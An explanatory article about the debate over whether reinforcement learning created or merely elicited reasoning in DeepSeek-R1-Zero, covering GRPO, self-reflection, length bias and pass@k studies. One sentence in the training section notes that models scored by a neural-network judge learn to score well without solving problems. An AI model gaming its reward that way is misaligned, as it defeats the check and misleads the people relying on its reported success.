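# Does reinforcement learning create reasoning or elicit it? The debate over DeepSeek-R1-Zero

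## What DeepSeek claimed for R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, along with a more polished model called DeepSeek-R1. Both write out long reasoning before they answer. On competition mathematics, both came close to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier. R1-Zero drew attention for how DeepSeek trained it. The company took a model trained only to continue text, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it for correct answers, without supplying worked examples to imitate. Over thousands of rounds, the answers grew longer and more accurate, and the model began to stop partway through a solution and recheck its steps.

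Researchers have argued since then about what happened in those training rounds. Some think reinforcement learning gave the model a new ability to reason. Others think the model had already picked up that ability from the text it was first trained on, and reinforcement learning only made it show more often. The answer affects how far the method can go, because training that only brings out existing abilities will eventually have none left to bring out.

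### Base models, fine-tuning and verifiable rewards

Every such model starts as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of one). R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If a base model is given a question, it continues the text, and may write more questions instead of an answer.

Developers usually deal with this through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning normally comes afterwards. In this stage, the model produces its own answers instead of imitating examples, and training makes the answers that score highly more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

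DeepSeek skipped the fine-tuning stage on purpose. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper that introduced both models, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that human-written solutions are not always the best training material, because they often leave out the reflection and checking that went into them. They suggested that a model left to develop its own approach might do better.

Two measures of success recur in the debate. Pass@1 is average accuracy, the chance that a single sampled answer is right. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on pass@1 and 90.0% on pass@64, so it solved some problems on only some of its attempts.

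### How the training worked

DeepSeek put each question into a short, fixed template describing a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. In this template, DeepSeek did not tell the model to reflect or use any particular strategy, but it did request a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer).

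The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple rules scored them. In mathematics, a program compared the final result with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. Answers also earned a reward for putting the reasoning inside the right tags, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because, in long training runs, models tend to find ways of scoring well with such a judge without solving the problem. The mathematics questions included no proofs because proofs are hard to check automatically.

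The rewards went into an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeek researcher Junxiao Song had proposed. GRPO scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the $G$ answers in a group earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, then answer $i$ gets the score, or "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

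where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and leave the format reward aside. Each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one of the 16 is correct, it scores just under 4, so the algorithm pushes hardest on rare successes.

The model's parameters then change so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\Big)$$

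averaged over questions. Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising $\rho_i$ for answers with positive scores, and lowering it for the rest, is the whole of the learning. The clipping removes the incentive to move very far in one update, and the last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that reference copy with the latest version from time to time, so the penalty did not tie R1-Zero to its base model for good.

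If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. GRPO can only strengthen something the model has already happened to write, which partly supports the sceptics. But by step 9,000, the model writing the answers is no longer the base model. Thousands of small shifts, each towards something the model could already do at that point, might add up to something the base model would practically never have done.

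DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. It reported that this took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or roughly $202,000 at rental prices. That figure excludes the far larger cost of making the base model.

### What changed during training

Average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, gave the final figure as 71.0%. This report uses the higher figure because it comes from the revised version of January 2026 and matches the one Nature Asia gave when *Nature* published the work in 2025. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, accuracy on the easier grades soon levelled off at 90 to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%.

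To avoid testing the model on problems it had already seen, DeepSeek removed from the base model's training text anything that shared a ten-token sequence with a test question or its solution, but conceded that this cannot catch paraphrases. Testing on newer problems is a better safeguard. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which took place after the base model's training text had been collected, so memorised solutions are a poor explanation for that score.

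The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though critics later traced part of the increase to a bias in GRPO. To measure self-reflection (text in which a model checks, doubts or revises its own earlier steps), DeepSeek had three people list ten words that signal it, including "mistake", "verify", "however" and "but". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the run. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

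These counts are weaker evidence than they look. A word like "but" has many uses besides self-doubt, and answers that are many times longer will contain more of almost any word. A fivefold rise also means the base model already used at least some of these words. The rise of "wait" is more striking because its use started close to zero. Yet DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, about when the spikes began. The first version of the paper had said that the growth in length was not the result of "external adjustments". A higher limit lets long, meandering answers finish and earn a reward, though it does not force a model to write more.

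The best-known example comes from partway through training, when an intermediate version of the model was working on an equation with nested square roots. It had squared both sides twice when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Then it started the problem again. DeepSeek adopted the phrase "aha moment" for this turn towards rethinking, and called it an aha moment for the researchers as well. The passage is vivid but proves little, because the second attempt opens by squaring both sides, just as the first did, and the printed sample stops before any answer. The team later cut back its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

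R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek made R1 largely to fix these defects. The debate centres on R1-Zero because DeepSeek used supervised examples to train R1.

### Daya Guo's part

According to the paper's note on contributions, Daya Guo and Peiyi Wang jointly demonstrated that rewarding only correct outcomes leads to long chains of thought, and they contributed equally to creating R1-Zero. Guo also worked on keeping the training stable and, with two colleagues, oversaw its final phase. Reliable outlets do not seem to have carried any public remarks by Guo about R1-Zero outside the paper. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) relayed a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that Guo had joined ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

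The claim that this kind of training "induces the emergence" of long reasoning is carefully worded. It describes behaviour, so someone who thinks the model already had the ability before this training could accept it.

### Support for both readings

The same ambiguity runs through the whole paper. Guo and colleagues began with the hypothesis that training without human examples would better encourage "novel reasoning capabilities". They conclude that "pre-trained checkpoints inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that the way to unlock this potential is with hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. Both can be true, but "novel" suggests that reinforcement learning creates abilities, while "unlock" suggests that it draws out what the model already had.

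The appendix leans towards the view that reinforcement learning unlocks abilities the base model already has. DeepSeek built the base model from ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add machine-written text. But some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The text also included a great deal of mathematics and code, with many examples of step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek says this exposure lets the base model generate "plausible solution candidates", and reinforcement learning then picks out and improves the good ones.

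DeepSeek first tried the same approach on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer and repetitive without becoming more accurate. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

Size cannot be the full explanation, because the paper also reports a success at 7 billion parameters with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The obvious difference from DeepSeek's failed 7-billion-parameter model is how much mathematics it had been trained on beforehand, but DeepSeek did not run the comparison that would isolate this effect.

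DeepSeek had a different reason for running the Qwen experiment. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data cannot have included output from that kind of reasoning model. This answers the suspicion that R1-Zero's training only revived a style learned from o1's output, but it leaves open whether ordinary mathematical writing, with its corrections and second attempts, had already taught the base model what it needed.

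A third experiment shows that reinforcement learning can leave a smaller model well short of the reasoning its network can support. DeepSeek applied more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model to imitate R1's written reasoning, a technique called distillation, the model scored 72.6%.

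### Three questions in one

Reinforcement learning *elicits* an ability if it makes the model do more often or more reliably something the base model could already do. It *creates* an ability if it gives the model one that the base model lacked, according to some stated test. A stated test is needed because a language model gives every possible string of text at least a tiny probability. Given unlimited attempts, the base model could produce any proof ever written, so nothing would count as new.

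Much of the disagreement comes from people applying different tests. They are asking at least three separate things about R1-Zero.

- **Was the behaviour new?** This is about the text itself: whether the base model already stopped to check and revise its work before any reinforcement learning. One can find out by sampling from the base model and reading what it writes. DeepSeek's word counts bear on this question and on neither of the others.

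- **Were the solved problems new?** Here the style of the reasoning is beside the point. What counts is whether R1-Zero solves problems that the base model fails on every one of a large, stated number of attempts. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% cannot settle it, because an average of 15.6% could mean that the base model always solved about one problem in six, or that it solved every problem about one time in six. Telling these apart takes a comparison of pass@k, with k large, before and after training.

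- **Were the skills new?** A model might crack a fresh problem by using an old method more reliably, with fewer slips over a long calculation. A new skill would be a procedure that the base model lacked, perhaps one assembled from simpler skills it did have, and it should carry over to problems unlike those in training. This is very hard to test on a model that has read much of the internet, since nobody can say with confidence which procedures it has already met.

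## Self-reflection in the base model

Within weeks of R1-Zero's release, a team from Sea AI Lab and two Singapore universities objected that its most celebrated behaviour was not new. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, reported finding self-reflection at "epoch 0", that is, in base models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. That was a blog post. In March much the same team published a fuller paper, Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), and its argument comes down to four claims:

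1. Base models, including the one behind R1-Zero, already write self-reflection.
2. Answers that contain self-reflection are not reliably more accurate than answers that don't.
3. Some of the accuracy that reinforcement learning seems to add was there all along, and an unsuitable prompt was hiding it.
4. Some of the growth in answer length comes from a flaw in GRPO.

If all four hold, longer and more reflective answers are poor evidence that training taught a model to reason. All four hold quite well for the small Qwen models that most researchers used to imitate DeepSeek's experiment, but the evidence is patchier for R1-Zero itself.

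### Reflection at "epoch 0"

For the blog post, Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to base models from several families and sampled eight answers per question at each of ten levels of randomness. They searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". The phrases appeared in answers from every family except Meta's Llama 3.

That test did not include R1-Zero's own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so for the March paper the team ran it on 500 MATH questions using DeepSeek's template. This model also produced self-reflection. Partway through a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another answer, it wrote "Aha!" before a trigonometric identity.

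Such passages are hard to count because an answer may tell the reader to increase a number "and check again" as a routine step in a search, with no doubt involved. Liu and colleagues therefore searched for 15 words and phrases that suggest self-reflection, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classify the answers as well, and combined the two methods so that each could filter out the other's mistakes. An AI judge used alone can get even the direction of a change wrong. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) checked two AI judges against human experts on 60 sentences from before and after a training run. The rate of genuine revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% by the experts' labels but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% by one judge's, because that judge marked revisions in the base model's text that the experts did not.

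Two details of the count limit what it can show about R1-Zero. A question counted as reflective if any of its eight answers was, so the count measures whether the base model ever reflects but gives little information about how often. The team also left "wait", the word whose sudden rise DeepSeek emphasized, off the list because they considered it too ambiguous. The Pascal's triangle answer proves that the base model could write "wait", but one example can't show how often it did.

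The finding is compatible with the rise in DeepSeek's own word counts, because self-reflection was present before reinforcement learning and became much more frequent afterwards. Liu and colleagues also found more self-reflection in R1-Zero than in its base model.

### Whether the reflection does any good

Neither the presence nor the frequency of self-reflection shows whether it is useful. The blog post introduced the term "superficial self-reflection" for reflection that doesn't improve the answer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, Liu and colleagues found reflection that confirmed correct answers and reflection that fixed wrong ones. In other cases, the model abandoned a correct answer or repeated itself without ever finishing. In the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter version, most reflective phrases appeared in wrong answers.

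The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For the first 88 steps, the model mainly learned to finish in the required format, which earned a small reward, and its answers got shorter. It then began retrying more, and its correct answers got longer. Liu and colleagues concluded that training turns superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection.

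This is a bigger concession than the blog post's title suggests. If training turned self-reflection that mostly failed into self-reflection that mostly works, the model gained a useful ability, even though the base model already produced the words.

In the March paper, Liu and colleagues also tested whether reflection is associated with accuracy in R1-Zero. They took questions on which at least one of eight answers showed reflection, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the reflective answers with the rest. The reflective answers were no more accurate on nearly half of the questions, and presumably more accurate on the others. The comparison also seems likely to understate the benefit of reflection. If a model tends to rethink when an attempt is going badly, its reflective answers start at a disadvantage, so equal accuracy would mean that reflection had helped. Liu and colleagues set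 aside another possible benefit, that reflection helps the model explore during training.

A better test is to plant an error and see whether the model reacts. Kou and colleagues did this with OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish its intermediate training stages. They gave the model the opening of a correct solution, or the same opening with one arithmetic mistake inserted. Reinforcement learning raised the rate at which "wait" appeared within two sentences of the mistake from 47.1% to 73.7%. After error-free openings, the rate rose only from 19.9% to 25.4%. In this model, training made the word both more common and a better sign of an error. It would be useful to run the same test on R1-Zero.

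### Gains that repair the prompt

A base model's score depends heavily on how one asks the question. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks with different prompts, and got these average accuracies:

| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question, no template | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
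| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Adding a few lines of instructions cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 38.2% to zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the prompt format closest to their training data.

Using the low score as the baseline exaggerates the gain from training. With suitable training questions, the smaller model reached about 40% whichever template the team trained it with. That is some 32 percentage points above its starting score with the R1-Zero template, but only about 7 above its starting score with the bare question. Most of the larger gain is reinforcement learning undoing damage done by the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of the wider literature. They argue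 that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the base model given a few worked examples, which require no further training.

Some improvement remains after the correction. The team's best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.4%, 13 percentage points above its base model with the best prompt.

The objection probably does not apply to DeepSeek's experiment. The template had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-V3-Base from its effect on Qwen. Without it, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the models tested to answer the question at all. When Liu and colleagues compared the base model with R1-Zero on MATH, they found that badly formatted answers were more common after training, so learning the format can't explain R1-Zero's gains there.

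### A length bias in GRPO

DeepSeek presented the growth of R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues found another cause in the algorithm. They worked from the version of GRPO that DeepSeek had published in 2024, which applies the clipped term in the objective to each token separately and then averages over the answer. An answer $i$ with $L_i$ tokens therefore contributes

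$$\frac{m_{i,1} + m_{i,2} + \cdots + m_{i,L_i}}{L_i}$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for token $t$, which uses that token's own ratio of new to old probability. At the start of an update every ratio equals 1, so the push on each token is proportional to $A_i/L_i$, the answer's score divided by its length.

The algorithm divides each answer's score by the number of tokens in the answer. If two wrong answers each score −1, each token in a 100-token answer gets a penalty of 0.01, while each token in a 1,000-token answer gets a penalty of 0.001. Tokens in a short correct answer are also reinforced more strongly than tokens in a long one, so the algorithm favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

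Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second distortion by giving extra weight to questions that are very hard or very easy. If only one of 16 answers is correct, its reward is 0.94 above the group's mean, compared with 0.5 for each correct answer when half are right. After the division, these margins become 3.9 and 1, so the ratio between them rises from less than two to nearly four.

The team's fix, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions and uses the same constant for every answer in place of its length. They compared the two algorithms on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Answers grew under both as the rewards rose, but only under ordinary GRPO did they keep growing after the rewards had begun to level off. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter under Dr. GRPO, and accuracy stayed about the same. So the bias accounted for only some of the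 lengthening in this model.

It is harder to say how much this bias explains in R1-Zero. The formula in DeepSeek's paper on R1-Zero scores whole answers and includes no division by length, and the lengths that Liu and colleagues measured only partly fit the bias. R1-Zero's wrong answers on MATH averaged about 8,200 characters, against 5,000 for its correct ones. The bias would make wrong answers longer, but harder questions also call for longer answers. Correct answers had also grown eightfold, from about 620 characters in the base model, although the bias favors shorter correct answers. Training that lengthened wrong answers could have lengthened correct ones too, since the model can't determine in advance whether an answer will be correct. Even so, such a large increase against the bias suggests that much of the extra length was useful.

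### Where the behaviour comes from

If reinforcement learning amplifies what a base model already does, the choice of base model should matter a lot. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two 3-billion-parameter base models identically on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches far more often than Llama.

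They then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples of this behaviour before the reinforcement learning began, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples that reached the wrong answer worked just as well, so Llama wasn't simply learning solutions. Filler text of the same length didn't help, so the improvement didn't come simply from having room to write more. This is good evidence that habits of checking and backtracking helped these models improve. When Llama started with few of those habits, 250 steps of reinforcement learning did not instil them, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning readily creates them, at least in models of this size.

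In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. They attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which can reinforce a model's existing tendencies even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason in Python code, which it could not run, and its answers were more often correct when it did so. During training with random rewards, the frequency of code reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

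The template effect may also contribute to the gain from random rewards. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the model started at 49.4% with Qwen's standard prompt, and random rewards raised it to about 71%. In the Sea AI Lab tests, the same base model scored 69% on MATH-500 without any training once the template was removed. Qwen may also have seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) re-tests random and other spurious rewards and attributes such unreliable results to data contamination. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the model's training data, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the others changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The random-reward results are a good reason to distrust findings from Qwen alone, but they don't show that correct rewards teach nothing.

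R1-Zero may also have inherited the word "wait" from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose training data included text by OpenAI's models. Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of the runs the word remained rare. OLMo-3 began using it during a late stage of ordinary training, on data that included worked reasoning from other models, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency. But none of the models in the 18 runs had more than 32 billion parameters, and a model can check its work without saying so. Late in training, for example, Gandhi's Qwen model stopped commenting on failed attempts and just tried the next combination.

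### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Comparing word counts before and after training can't show which changes in wording made the model more accurate. To test this, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, altered the text of Qwen3-4B-Base as the model generated it. They measured how much each alteration recovered of the accuracy gained by training the same model with GRPO. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, that training had raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

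In the simplest version of the elicitation theory, training only makes the base model's most likely answers more likely. Power sampling imitates this effect without training by drawing answers in proportion to a power of their original probability. With the fourth power, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The sampler can't draw from this distribution directly, so it repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and accepts or rejects each change.

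Sharpening the base model's preferences in this way raised its MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, well short of the trained model's 84.4%. On the AIME, it did not consistently beat always choosing the most likely next token. The sampler also left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition, so a better sampler or a longer output limit might improve the results.

Next, they let the two models write together. At every step both models read the text so far, and the experimenters compared each one's top choice for the next token. Where the choices matched, the base model carried on sampling as usual. Where they differed, the trained model's choice went in. This happened at about 4% of positions, and it raised pass@1 to 18.44%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. (The 95% interval is wide, from 77% to 109%.)

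The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's answers and close to the length of the trained model's. Only four per cent of the tokens, around 250 in a typical answer, came from the trained model, but each one changed the base model's input for the rest of the answer.

The trained model habitually opens with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, then leaving it alone, raised pass@1 to 13.23%. That single word produced 35% of the gain. It probably steers the base model towards a kind of text it could already produce, in which people work through problems carefully, rather than giving it a new ability.

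The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce this gain by inserting "Wait" by rule to prompt reflection, although the trained model wrote the word about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times. One rule inserted it in places such as the start of a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.48%. Another inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, and all 282 answers that received six or more insertions were wrong.

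A comparison across papers supports the same conclusion. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own GRPO recipe. Their model's use of "wait" stayed close to zero, yet it reached 84.1% on MATH-500, nearly the same as Zhang's model.

Starting a check at the right moment seems to be what matters. On one 2025 problem, the base model could do most of the necessary check but did not start it unprompted. The problem asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation, and the solutions fall into two families of 51 and 67 pairs. The base model failed on all 16 attempts, two of which gave the simple total, 118. In an answer written partly by each model, the trained model added "Wait" just after that total, where the base model would have started a new heading. The base model then wrote most of the check, which showed that the pair (0, 0) belonged to both families, and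 answered 117.

However, few of the borrowed tokens involve reflection. Zhang and colleagues sorted the borrowed tokens in 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Openings and pauses made up under 3% of these tokens, while ordinary changes of wording made up three-quarters. Many of the wording changes may be paraphrases that make no difference, and nobody has yet worked out which ones produce the gain.

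The base model's uncertainty marked the difficult decisions, and training improved the choices made there. A classifier that saw only the base model's confidence and the position in the text could identify the points where the two models' predictions diverged most, scoring 0.97 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But taking the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement, after the same "Alright", gave only 14.74%.

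This result doesn't fit neatly with either the view that reinforcement learning creates reasoning or the view that it elicits it. The trained model's choices depend on the problem, so they are more than a change of style, yet the base model can usually continue from them without help. They also don't show that training made new problems solvable. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 61.64% and the trained model 61.40%, so the trained model no longer had a lead. The combination of the two models solved 67.50%, but it requires running both at every step. Its advantage over the trained model is statistically significant, while its advantage over the base model falls just short of significance. Zhang and colleagues note that a finite number of attempts cannot reveal everything a base model can produce.

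## Problems the base model could not solve

A trained model's lead over its base model can disappear when both get enough attempts at a problem, as it did at 256 attempts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) uses this pattern to make the best-known argument that reinforcement learning only elicits reasoning. The paper was later a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

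Yue and colleagues count a problem as within a model's ability if the model solves it at least once in k attempts, where k is large. The set of such problems is the model's coverage. They found that base models match or overtake their RLVR-trained versions in coverage as k grows, and concluded that RLVR makes correct solutions more frequent without adding to the problems the model can solve.

### How a lead can vanish

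Suppose a test has two problems, and training has these effects on a model's chance of solving each in one attempt:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | about 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Over 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A, and its chance of solving B is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. The trained model solves A but never B. From 18 attempts onward, the base model is expected to solve more of the two problems than the trained model. The trained model is still the better choice for getting an answer on the first try, and Yue and colleagues don't dispute that. They use pass@k to measure which problems a model can solve when given many attempts.

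Making k attempts once gives a noisy estimate, so they use a standard estimator. The model writes $n$ answers to each problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, and $c$ of them are correct. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If one of four answers is correct and $k$ is 2, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate is 50%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true value. The obvious shortcut, putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into $1-(1-p)^k$, gives 44% here and is too low on average.

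Yue and colleagues set $n$ equal to the largest $k$ on each curve. At that $k$ there is only one possible selection of samples, so each problem scores 0 or 1, and the estimator provides no smoothing at the far end of the curve, which matters most to their argument. On the AIME, which has 30 problems, a single lucky answer can move the score by 3.3 points.

### The experiments

Yue and colleagues used six mathematics benchmarks to compare base models with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. The base models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, but the starting models for those tests had already been fine-tuned or distilled. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. An unsuitable prompt can badly hurt a base model's performance, so this choice probably understated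 what the base models could solve.

The trained models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, many of them in physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two models with especially strong AIME results, one of them from Liu and colleagues, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still ended up behind.

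The results for individual problems are more informative than the averages. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On 500 MATH problems, with 128 attempts each, the base model solved 18 that the trained model did not, and the trained model solved 5 that the base model did not. When Yue and colleagues gave the base model 1,024 attempts at those 5, it solved them all. They do not report giving the trained model extra attempts at the other 18.

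They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and measured how its scores (in per cent) changed:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, unseen problems | Pass@256, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

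Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on similar unseen ones. That looks like overfitting to a small set of problems, which may explain part of the lost coverage. If so, more varied training problems should help.

Coverage had barely changed at step 150. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms at about this stage, and pass@256 on the unseen problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On the MATH problems, all six trained models solved between one and six more problems than the base model at k = 256. These results are stronger evidence that RLVR failed to widen coverage than that it always narrows it.

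One possible cause of narrowing is that trained models give less varied answers. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the randomness of a trained model's sampling until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its coverage improved a little but stayed below the base model's.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), by a separate team, reports the same basic result with smaller models. RLVR on 7,500 MATH questions made Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters more accurate but did not raise their pass@k at large k.

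### DeepSeek had seen it before

More than a year before Yue and colleagues' paper, DeepSeek had reported a similar pattern in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO. Daya Guo and Peiyi Wang, who later created R1-Zero, were among its co-authors. *DeepSeekMath* tested a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. Training improved the accuracy of a majority vote among K answers "but not Pass@K". The paper said the gain seemed to come from "boosting the correct response from TopK rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities".

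This is close to Yue and colleagues' conclusion, but the DeepSeek team treated it as a possible weakness of their set-up. They had trained only on questions from the earlier fine-tuning stage and sampled answers in the simplest way. They suggested that new questions and better exploration might change the outcome. They had also used a neural network to score answers, a method DeepSeek dropped when training R1-Zero to reason. The finding shows that R1-Zero's creators knew about the problem, but not whether R1-Zero had it too.

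### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k for mathematics normally checks only the final answer, and with enough attempts a model may get it right by luck. This is a serious problem for the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. That is close to the 77% that the 7-billion-parameter base model scored, although real models don't guess uniformly. Guessing also tends to favour base models, because their answers vary more.

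Yue and colleagues were aware of this, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one correct chain of thought. The trained model's figure was 23 out of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 7, and 5 of the 6 clear cases had sound reasoning, compared with 4 of 6 for the trained model.

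These checks show that the base model's successes weren't all luck. But before the AIME check, Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could sometimes get them right without any written reasoning. Removing them makes sense for finding real solutions, but it means the check excludes the problems where guessing inflates the ordinary score most.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same formula, except that $c$ counts only correct answers with correct reasoning. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained by RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek checked each solution three times.

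The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but under the stricter measure the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which postdate the base model's training data. It was much smaller on two easier benchmarks, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues think this is because the model's training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

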